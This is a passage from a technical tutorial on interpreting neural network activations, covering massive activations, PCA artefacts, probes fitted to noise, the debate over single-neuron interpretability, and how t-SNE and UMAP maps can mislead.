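A different remedy came from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid computes from the vector at the current position. A head can then output almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. They tested this on a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens:

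| Version | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Gate limited to factors from 0.5 to 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate adds parameters, but an ungated control with about twice as many extra parameters reached only 5.964. In smaller models, gating also nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training error and allowed training at a learning rate at which the ungated model failed.

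The restricted gate in the last row left most of the outliers in place but still gave almost half of the improvement in perplexity, which suggests that removing outliers doesn't explain the whole gain. Qiu and colleagues credit part of it to the extra nonlinear step, and offer smaller activations only as a possible reason for the steadier training. They had compared more than 30 variants, so the plots helped more to explain a successful design than to prompt it.

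Massive activations are still common. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call them pervasive and trace their appearance to a single input coordinate of one MLP. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise describes them as emerging abruptly in one layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same rise, plateau and fall in Qwen3 as in the older Llama 2. They then trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models to see which choices matter:

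| Setting changed | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 520 | 9.8 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay (a steady shrinking of weights in training) | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Slower-changing optimiser average | 1,855 | 10.7 |

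Designers can thus remove most of the outliers with little or no loss of model quality. However, the size of the largest activation is a poor guide to that quality, since the last two models in the table have almost the same largest activation but are the best and worst of those listed.

Normalising a block's outputs does not always prevent very large activations either. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalise both before and after each block, yet Owen and colleagues report activations in them beyond the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format with a maximum of about 65,500. Larger values become infinities in float16, so it is safer to save activations from such a model in bfloat16, which has a much wider range, or as 32-bit numbers.

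### Normal curves and ambiguous ones

A network can have good activation statistics and still be useless. With s = sqrt(2/n), the RMS curve is level even before training. Changing the output rule does not affect the hidden activations, as the XOR example shows, so faulty output weights can be found only by testing the outputs, not from histograms or norm curves of the hidden layers.

But an odd statistic usually has more than one possible cause. A very long vector may come from errors in the data, an unstable training run, or a constant that the model depends on. A quick check is whether the extreme value recurs at the same coordinate across unrelated inputs. If it does, a corrupted file is unlikely, but the model doesn't necessarily depend on the value, as the results for OPT-6.7B show.

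A study can also find outliers because of how it defines them. Darcet and colleagues set their cutoff at 150 because the histogram had a gap there. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% of norms, which labels 2% of tokens as outliers in any model, even if the histogram has no second peak. Definitions based on a ratio to the median have a similar weakness. Owen and colleagues tried a training method that cut the largest activation in their one-billion-parameter model from 1,416 to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the model still met the definition of massive activations.

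Input format also affects activation statistics. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the text began with the special start-of-text token. If such a peak disappears after a software update, the first thing to check is whether the new version still adds that token.

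## Linear projections: principal components and chosen axes

A linear projection applies the same weights to every activation vector, so a dot's position has an exact meaning, and an analyst can add new inputs without moving the old ones. If the axes are perpendicular and each axis's weight vector has length 1, the projection never increases the distance between two points. Two dots 5 units apart in the plot are therefore at least 5 units apart in the full space.

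The axes still have to be chosen. PCA derives them from the data, while an analyst with a specific question can pick a direction relevant to it. The Grand Tour is an animation that rotates smoothly through many pairs of axes, so no single pair has to be chosen.

### PCA step by step

The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. PCA is still the usual choice in many sciences. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that linear projections such as PCA were far more common than t-SNE or UMAP, and that people often misread all kinds of projection.

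Four activation vectors from a layer with two units are enough to show the calculation: (7, 4), (6, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

1. Centre the data. The average vector is (5, 3), and subtracting it gives (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2).
2. Form the covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Both variances are (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The covariance, the average product of the two coordinates, is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.
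3. Find the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5). The stretch factors, 4.5 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector.
4. Project. Scale each eigenvector to length 1, then multiply it with each centred vector and add up. The four points land at 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12 on the first axis, and at 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71 on the second.
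5. Report the explained variance, which is each eigenvalue divided by their sum. The first axis keeps 4.5/5 = 90%.

No other straight axis keeps more variance than the first principal component. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so two PCA plots that are mirror images of each other show the same result.

A high explained variance doesn't guarantee that the plot shows what the analyst is looking for. Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9, 4 and 1. Two equally common classes sit at +1 and −1 on the third coordinate and have the same distribution on the other two. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, they are also the principal components. A plot of the first two components keeps (9 + 4)/14 = 93% of the variance, but the classes overlap completely. The third component, with the remaining 7%, separates them perfectly. Variance is a poor guide to what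 the network uses, so several later components are worth plotting too.

### Arches and curves that PCA produces by itself

PCA can also produce a striking shape from data with very little structure. The best known is an arch, or a horseshoe if its ends curl inwards. It appears when the inputs vary smoothly along one scale, such as date or temperature, and each unit is active over only part of that scale. For example, three inputs in order along the scale might have activation vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Neighbours are 1.41 units apart. If the points lay on a straight line, the first and third would be 2.83 apart, but they are only 2 apart, because the distance stops growing once two vectors have no active units in common. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so the path through them bends.

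In a long series where the similarity of two inputs depends only on their distance along the scale, the principal components are roughly cosine waves. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the scale, the first component is close to cos(πt) and the second to cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the second component against the first puts the dots near a parabola. The vectors also follow a curved path in the full space. Both axes depend on the date alone, so it would be a mistake to read the vertical axis as a second property of the inputs, such as one that separates the middle dates from the early and late ones. Diaconis and colleagues analysed the mathematics of horseshoes in 2008, and Morton and colleagues studied them in microbial data in 2017. De Bodt and colleagues cite both papers on the artefacts of low-dimensional plots.

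Random walks, in which each step goes in a random direction, produce equally regular curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, examined the common practice of using PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training. They proved that for a long random walk in many dimensions, most of the variance falls on the first few components. The walk's projection onto any two components traces a Lissajous curve, the figure formed by two oscillations of different frequencies.

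The variance of the kth component is proportional to 1/k², so the first component keeps 6/π², or 61%, of the total variance and the second keeps 15%. A plot of a purely random walk on these two components therefore shows a parabola and captures 76% of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined two real training runs, one of a linear model on small photographs and one of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The variances were distributed much like those of a random walk with drift, whose steps share a slight common direction.

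The paper is about weights, but the mathematics applies to any series of vectors that builds up from roughly independent steps. Each block of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, so a plot of one token's vector after each block could show such a curve even if the added vectors were random. A useful comparison is a simulated random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths, because only the differences between the two plots need an explanation.

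### Axes chosen for a purpose

To check whether a layer separates two particular classes, an analyst can choose an axis for that purpose. The position of a vector v on an axis with direction w is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the length of w. The simplest direction is a single unit, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. Another is the difference between the two classes' average vectors. In the three-coordinate example this difference is (0, 0, 2), and projecting onto it recovers the separation that the PCA plot lost. An analyst can also train a linear probe to distinguish the classes and use its weights as w.

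The class-mean and probe directions can differ a lot. Suppose a layer has two units with activations c + s and s, where c is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and s is normally distributed noise, unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 3. The class averages differ only on the first unit, so the class-mean axis is that unit alone, and a cut at zero misclassifies 37% of inputs. A probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second activation from the first. This leaves only c, so the probe makes no errors. Both units get weights of equal size, although the second unit's activation is unrelated to the class. A large probe weight is therefore not evidence that a unit responds to the property being probed.

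The other axis of the scatterplot is often the first principal component of what remains after subtracting each vector's projection onto w.

### Directions fitted to noise

Class-mean and probe axes both depend on the labels, and in a wide layer this is enough to make noise look organised. A probe gives each input the score w·v + b. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other gives one linear equation per input. The unknowns are b and the D weights, one per dimension. If there are at most D + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for any labels.

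In D dimensions, a flat boundary can separate D + 1 points in general position under any labelling. In two dimensions, this means a line can split any three corners of the XOR square in every possible way, but no line can give all four corners their XOR labels. In a language model with 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4,097 points, so a probe can fit the activations from 200 prompts to labels of +1 and −1 assigned by coin toss. A somewhat larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary can still produce half of all possible labellings of 2(D + 1) points, which here is 8,194.

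Class means have the same weakness, even though computing them involves no training. Suppose the 200 vectors are pure noise with a variance of 1 in every coordinate, and the coin puts 100 in each group. In each coordinate, the difference between the two groups' averages then has a variance of 2/100 by chance. Over 4,096 coordinates, these differences add up to a distance of about √(4,096 × 0.02) ≈ 9. Each group has a standard deviation of only about 1 along the line between the averages, so the plot shows two tight clouds with a wide gap. Picking a single unit after looking at the labels is a milder form of the same error. The best of 4,096 noise units will typically show a gap of about half a standard deviation.

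The remedy is to fit the direction on some of the prompts and plot only the others. In the noise example, the held-out points from both groups fall into one cloud midway between the original two. Prompts written from the same template should go on the same side of the split, or the held-out prompts will be near-copies of those used for fitting.

Testing on held-out points rules out chance, but the conclusion can still be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probing, among other methods, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. An untrained network gives different vectors to different words,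 so a probe may well separate prompts about cats from prompts about dogs, even held-out ones. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained copy shows how much of the separation comes from training.

### The dispute over single units

A single unit chosen in advance is an attractive axis if its activations have a definite meaning, because it needs no fitting. For years, many researchers thought that most units' activations had no definite meaning. The standard example was unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. The unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

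The leading explanation was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. On this view, a feature such as "cat" is a direction across many units, and a network can hold more features than it has units. Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as with (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, projecting onto its own direction gives 1 and projecting onto the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two features are present, the projection onto each one's direction is only 0.5, so the arrangement works well only for features that rarely occur together. A plot of the first unit alone would mix all three. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* therefore looked for the directions themselves by training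 a second model to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of directions.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most units in modern networks are legible. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition. He re-examined unit 4e:55 and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape. Fox faces and rising flames also activate the unit, while rounded shapes suppress it, according to DeepTech深科技's Chinese news report on the essay, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026).

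The other classic case was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated "dog" units. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, 高 (2026) reports that Cammarata's team now thinks these units respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. Researchers had judged the units from synthetic images optimised to activate them, and those images came to look like dogs because the training photographs contained many more dogs than cars.

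Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on finding a better name for a unit. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of them were. So a shortage of units can't have made the mixing unavoidable, although this doesn't settle what caused it in the original network. He also cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained from scratch. He reports that each unit came to cover a broader category, such as curves and rings of every orientation, rather than the mix of unrelated features we would expect if networks pack features together when space runs out.

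Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit's range grows by related steps. For example, one language-model unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's range) have one main job. He adds that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far the count extends into weak activations.

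By contrast, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that in 2023 GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 units, or 1.7%. The two percentages come from different models and criteria, so the gap between them is not very informative. In a more informative test on 200 randomly chosen units, AI agents used written explanations of the units to compose new texts. DeepTech深科技 reports that 76% of the texts meant to activate a unit did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts meant not to activate it.

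In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Units had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. So when a plot uses a single unit as an axis, the points in the crowded middle are the least worth interpreting. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

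Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP units as with directions from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates units and what the units add to the output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, which would look like a random mixture if one considered only what activates the unit. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

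The sharpest criticism is that a plot of one or two units shows a tiny part of what goes into a single prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results don't contradict the claim that each unit is legible.

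Even if MLP units were easy to interpret, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She doesn't expect it in MLP units because she thinks interference would cause too much noise there. She also notes that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are units. Units that respond to several features don't prove superposition either. If a two-unit layer represents two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both units respond to both features, even though there are no more features than units.

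Even an interpretable unit may not be the best axis for a given property. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

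## Neighbour-based maps: t-SNE and UMAP

Two straight axes can hide groups that lie well apart in the full space, as happened when the class difference fell on the third principal component. Neighbour-based maps don't use such axes. A program moves the dots around the page until most near neighbours in the full space are close together. The standard methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both can show ten groups in one picture, which two principal components rarely can. Standard t-SNE has no formula for a vector's position on the map, so adding new inputs means recomputing the whole map.

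### How t-SNE makes a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, built the method on an earlier one called SNE. It has five steps.

1. Turn distances into affinities. Centre a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σ_i on each point i. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the full space, the affinity of i for j is

   p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / (sum of exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²) over all other points k)

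   The affinities of i for all other points add up to 1.

2. Set each width. The analyst chooses one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the σ_i that gives each point this perplexity. It equals 2^H, where H is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits, and works as a smooth count of neighbours: ten equal affinities have a perplexity of 10. (Language-model perplexity has a similar formula but measures prediction error.)

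3. Make the affinities symmetric. For n points, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n.

4. Compute affinities on the page. If m_ij is the distance between two dots, q_ij is 1/(1 + m_ij²), divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs.

5. Move the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the q values are from the p values:

   loss = sum over all pairs of p_ij × log(p_ij/q_ij)

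For step 2, suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a width of σ = 1, its affinities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, a perplexity of 1.7. With σ = 2, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, a perplexity of 2.8. To reach the same perplexity, points in crowded regions need smaller widths than points in sparse regions. Two groups of the same shape that are far apart therefore get almost the same affinities even if one is ten times as wide, and t-SNE draws them at about the same size.

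The loss penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant vectors close together. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map gives it q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46 to the loss. If the values are swapped, so that distant vectors end up as close dots, the pair's own term is about −0.005. The loss penalises this second error only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a high q for this pair leaves less for pairs with high p.

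Step 4 uses a different curve from step 1 because a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a page only three can. SNE used a Gaussian on the page too, and many weak attractions between moderately distant points pulled the dots together in the middle. The curve 1/(1 + m²) has a much heavier tail. Before the division by the sum, a value of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.33 under either curve, but a value of 0.01 corresponds to 2.1 under the Gaussian and 9.9 under the new curve, so moderately dissimilar points can sit much further apart.

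Each pair of dots acts like a spring that pulls them together when p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushes them apart when p_ij is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the p values by 4 for the first 50 rounds of movement, a trick they called early exaggeration. The stronger attraction gathers groups into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another into a better arrangement. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) gives a factor of 12 for the first several hundred rounds.

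### UMAP's neighbour graph and its actual loss

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) justify UMAP with algebraic topology. The algorithm builds a weighted graph of neighbours and then draws it.

For each point i, the program finds the k nearest neighbours. If ρ_i is the distance to the nearest of them, neighbour j gets the weight

exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i)/σ_i)

The nearest neighbour's weight is therefore always 1, and points outside the k nearest get 0. UMAP sets σ_i so that the k weights add up to log2(k), or 3.9 for the default of 15 neighbours. It then merges the two weights between each pair of points, u and v, into u + v − uv, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.7.

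On the page, the similarity s of two dots is 1/(1 + a m^(2b)), where m is their distance and a and b depend on a setting called the minimum distance. The published loss is a cross-entropy. With w for a pair's merged weight, it is

loss = −(sum over all pairs of w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s))

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes apart pairs with low weights. For any one pair, the loss is smallest when s = w.

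UMAP picks neighbour pairs at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and pulls each chosen pair together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two dots away from a few randomly chosen dots, five by default. Computing every push would be slow, since 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated what this shortcut minimises on average. The pulls have the intended strength, but the pushes are far too weak. The factor 1 − w, which is 1 for most pairs, becomes approximately

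5 × (3.9 + 3.9)/(2 × 10,000) ≈ 0.002

for 10,000 points and the default settings. With this factor, a pair's loss is smallest when s = w/(w + 0.002). A weight of 0.1 then has a target similarity of 0.98 instead of 0.1, and a weight of 1 has a target of 0.998. UMAP in effect minimises a loss for a yes-or-no graph, in which two points are either neighbours or not.

Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on measurements of cells from a small worm by inverting the positive weights, so that each point's most distant listed neighbour counted most. The map looked similar, if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The points were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from their true positions, yet it shrank the ring's width almost to a line. A thin curve in a UMAP plot may therefore be a broad band in the full space.

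### What the settings do

| Setting | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (t-SNE) or number of neighbours (UMAP) | Fine detail, but groups may break up and random clumps may look like clusters | Broader structure, but small groups may merge |
| Minimum distance (UMAP) | Dots pack into dense clumps | Dots spread out and are easier to tell apart |
| Exaggeration in the last rounds (t-SNE) | Islands of dots lie close to each other | Islands shrink and the gaps between them widen |

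Typical perplexities for t-SNE are between 5 and 50, according to van der Maaten and Hinton. A group needs more members than the perplexity to form its own neighbourhood. In a group of ten with a perplexity of 30, each point has only nine others near it, so the Gaussian around it widens until some of its affinity goes to points outside the group, which then pull on the group in the map. Setting the number of neighbours too low causes a different problem. McInnes and colleagues used UMAP to map points drawn uniformly at random from a solid cube, which has no clusters. With few neighbours, UMAP turned random unevenness in the sample into apparent structure.

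McInnes and colleagues call UMAP's minimum distance an essentially aesthetic setting. Late exaggeration in t-SNE matters more because it changes the gaps between clusters, which readers notice first. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* recommends it for making clusters easier to distinguish, and demonstrates it on a million images of digits with a factor of 12 in the last 250 of 1,000 rounds. Because the gaps depend partly on the factor the analyst chooses, the caption should give it.

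The metric, the formula for distance in the full space, determines which points count as neighbours. Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Cosine distance depends only on the angle, so it gives the same neighbours as Euclidean distance would if every vector were scaled to unit length. McInnes and colleagues used cosine distance for three million word vectors.

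Initialisation, the choice of starting positions, mostly affects where groups of points lie relative to each other. Once two groups are far apart, almost no affinity connects them, so swapping their places hardly changes the loss, and the final layout may preserve the starting one. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions close together. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph and already reflects some large-scale structure. McInnes and colleagues suggested that UMAP preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht report that Kobak and Linderman later traced this advantage to the starting positions, as t-SNE captured more of the global structure when it had a similar start.

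### When real clusters appear

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows some kinds of cluster. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase for data with well-separated clusters. According to *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), they proved that each cluster of dots shrinks exponentially fast to a small size, but gave only an informal argument that different clusters end up in different places. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are roughly spherical and well separated in the data, including samples from several Gaussians whose centres are far enough apart.

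Activation vectors may not meet these conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which t-SNE failed to reveal the clear clusters in real data sets that violate the proof's conditions. A t-SNE map without visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

The theorems also show only that clusters in the data produce clusters on the map. Someone looking at a published map needs to know whether the clusters they see exist in the data, and the theorems don't establish that.

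### Wide gaps from almost no separation

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot do not imply well-separated clusters in the data. They mainly measure separation with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The data set's score is the average over all points.

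The failure follows from the first formula of t-SNE. Add the same constant C to every squared distance. Each exponential then becomes

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities and their perplexities stay the same, so the program finds the same widths. Since t-SNE uses only these affinities from the data, every possible map has the same loss as before.

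Take two groups with distances of 1 within each group and 2 between them, and add 100 to each squared distance:

| | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score | Within-group affinity ÷ between-group affinity (σ² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | e³ ≈ 20 |
| After adding 100 | √101 ≈ 10.05 | √104 ≈ 10.20 | 0.015 | e³ ≈ 20 |

In the second data set, all the points are almost equally far apart, but the t-SNE map is unchanged because the affinity ratio depends on the difference between the squared distances, which is still 3. Giving each point an extra coordinate of its own, set to √50 for that point and 0 for all others, produces such data because it adds 50 + 50 = 100 to every squared distance.

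Bergam and colleagues proved that any t-SNE map with visible clusters can come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They also built a counterpart to a real data set of 2,638 blood cells. The counterpart's clusters were much less separated, but its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. If PCA is used first to reduce the dimensions, the maps no longer match exactly, but in their tests data sets with very different separations still gave similar maps.

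UMAP has a similar weakness. Its weights depend on d_ij − ρ_i, so adding a constant to all the distances, rather than to their squares, leaves the weights unchanged. In the blood-cell experiment, the clusters in the UMAP plot moved but looked as distinct as before.

However, the order of the neighbours is the same in both data sets. In the example, every point is still closer to all members of its own group than to any point outside it. The islands correctly show which points are near each other, and only the width of the gap is misleading.

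An exact counterpart of n points also needs n − 1 dimensions, so a layer with 4,096 units can contain an exact counterpart of at most 4,097 points. Approximate counterparts have no such limit, because ordinary noise produces them. If every vector has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.035 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the noise adds about 10 to every squared distance, give or take 0.2. The silhouette score in the example then falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. Insensitivity to an added constant is useful here, because it lets t-SNE recover two real groups that the noise has nearly hidden. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, which others had described earlier. But the map alone doesn't show whether a gap comes from a large separation or from a small one that t-SNE has magnified.

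### Unstable maps

Because of the same cancellation, a tiny change in the data can sometimes produce a very different map. For example, two data sets can have completely different maps even though all the squared distances in both are between 1 and 4. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance moves them all to between 1,001 and 1,004. Each data set keeps its own map, but no pair's squared distance differs by more than 0.3% between the two. Bergam and colleagues proved that this is possible for any two maps t-SNE can produce, however close the data sets are required to be. In a demonstration with 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of up to 1% led to very different pictures.

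They chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that random errors of 1% would have the same effect. But nearly equal distances are common in high-dimensional data, and de Bodt and colleagues cite them as a reason methods that try to preserve all distances often fail to produce useful maps.

### Outliers and added points

A t-SNE map cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme. Step 3 gives every point a total affinity of at least 1/(2n), however far it is from the rest. A dot far from all others on the map would have almost no affinity there, so t-SNE moves it closer to reduce the mismatch. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large data sets, the gap between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or 3.3 map units if the rest are less than one unit wide.

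In practice, the gap was rarely above 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. Corrupted inputs and vectors with massive activations may therefore look like ordinary points or like another cluster. Vector norms and a PCA plot are better for finding them.

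A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than one far away. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

This happens because, in high-dimensional space, the added point can be closer to most points than they are to each other. Suppose each group has a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 coordinates and the centres are 20 units apart. Two members of the same group are typically √4,000 ≈ 63 units apart, but the added point is only about √(2,000 + 100) ≈ 46 units from each of them. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes much of the affinity that members of the same group had with one another. The effect is strongest at low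 perplexities. An analyst could cause it by accident, for instance by including the average vector to mark the centre of the plot.

UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shape of its clusters. Distorting a map of real text also took more points. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points between the clusters roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not blur the topics.

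### Limits on every flat map

A better algorithm would not remove all such errors. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies when a map of any kind can keep all neighbours closer than some distance r and all other pairs at least r apart.

On a page, this is impossible if even one point has six neighbours and no two of the six are neighbours of each other. All six dots must lie less than r from the central dot and at least r from one another. Any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and six such angles don't fit in a full circle. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more such neighbours. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the average is an extreme case, with hundreds of neighbours that are far from each other.

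Snoeck and colleagues proved that, for almost all patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to place neighbours closer than non-neighbours grows at least in proportion to log n. This holds even if the map may place some non-neighbours closer than some neighbours, within a fixed ratio. The requirement is only slightly weaker if every point has the same small number of neighbours. It also remains when the data has clear clusters, if the map must leave a margin between neighbours and non-neighbours. Any map with a fixed number of dimensions therefore misplaces neighbours for almost all patterns among sufficiently many points.

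"Almost all" here means almost all mathematically possible patterns, and the patterns in activation vectors are not a random sample of these. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what happens when the data lie on a smooth curve or surface. In their main results, a map fails if it misplaces even one neighbour, so we can't tell from these results whether a typical map gets 1% or 60% of the neighbourhoods wrong. The theorem is about individual neighbours, so it is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE can keep whole clusters apart.

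### Reading a map and using it

| Feature of the map | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots side by side | The vectors are probably near neighbours | How close they are in the full space |
| Separate islands | Most near neighbours are in the same island | How far apart the groups are |
| A large or dense island | Many inputs, if it has many dots | How widely the group spreads |
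| Two islands next to each other | Little, unless different starting positions give the same result | Whether the groups are related |

Defenders of these maps reply that the maps are meant to help people form hypotheses, not test them. The maps do often preserve useful neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 MNIST digits without using the labels, then classified each digit by the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with all 784 pixel values and 5.13% with only the two map coordinates. Sevens with a crossbar formed a small separate cluster, although the labels don't distinguish them from other sevens.

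This is a good defence of exploratory use, and most of the failures above matter less if the analyst checks the full vectors before drawing a conclusion. The defence doesn't cover papers that present the gaps in a map as a measurement of how well a network separates its classes. Even in exploration, an analyst is unlikely to form a hypothesis about an outlier or cluster that the map has hidden.

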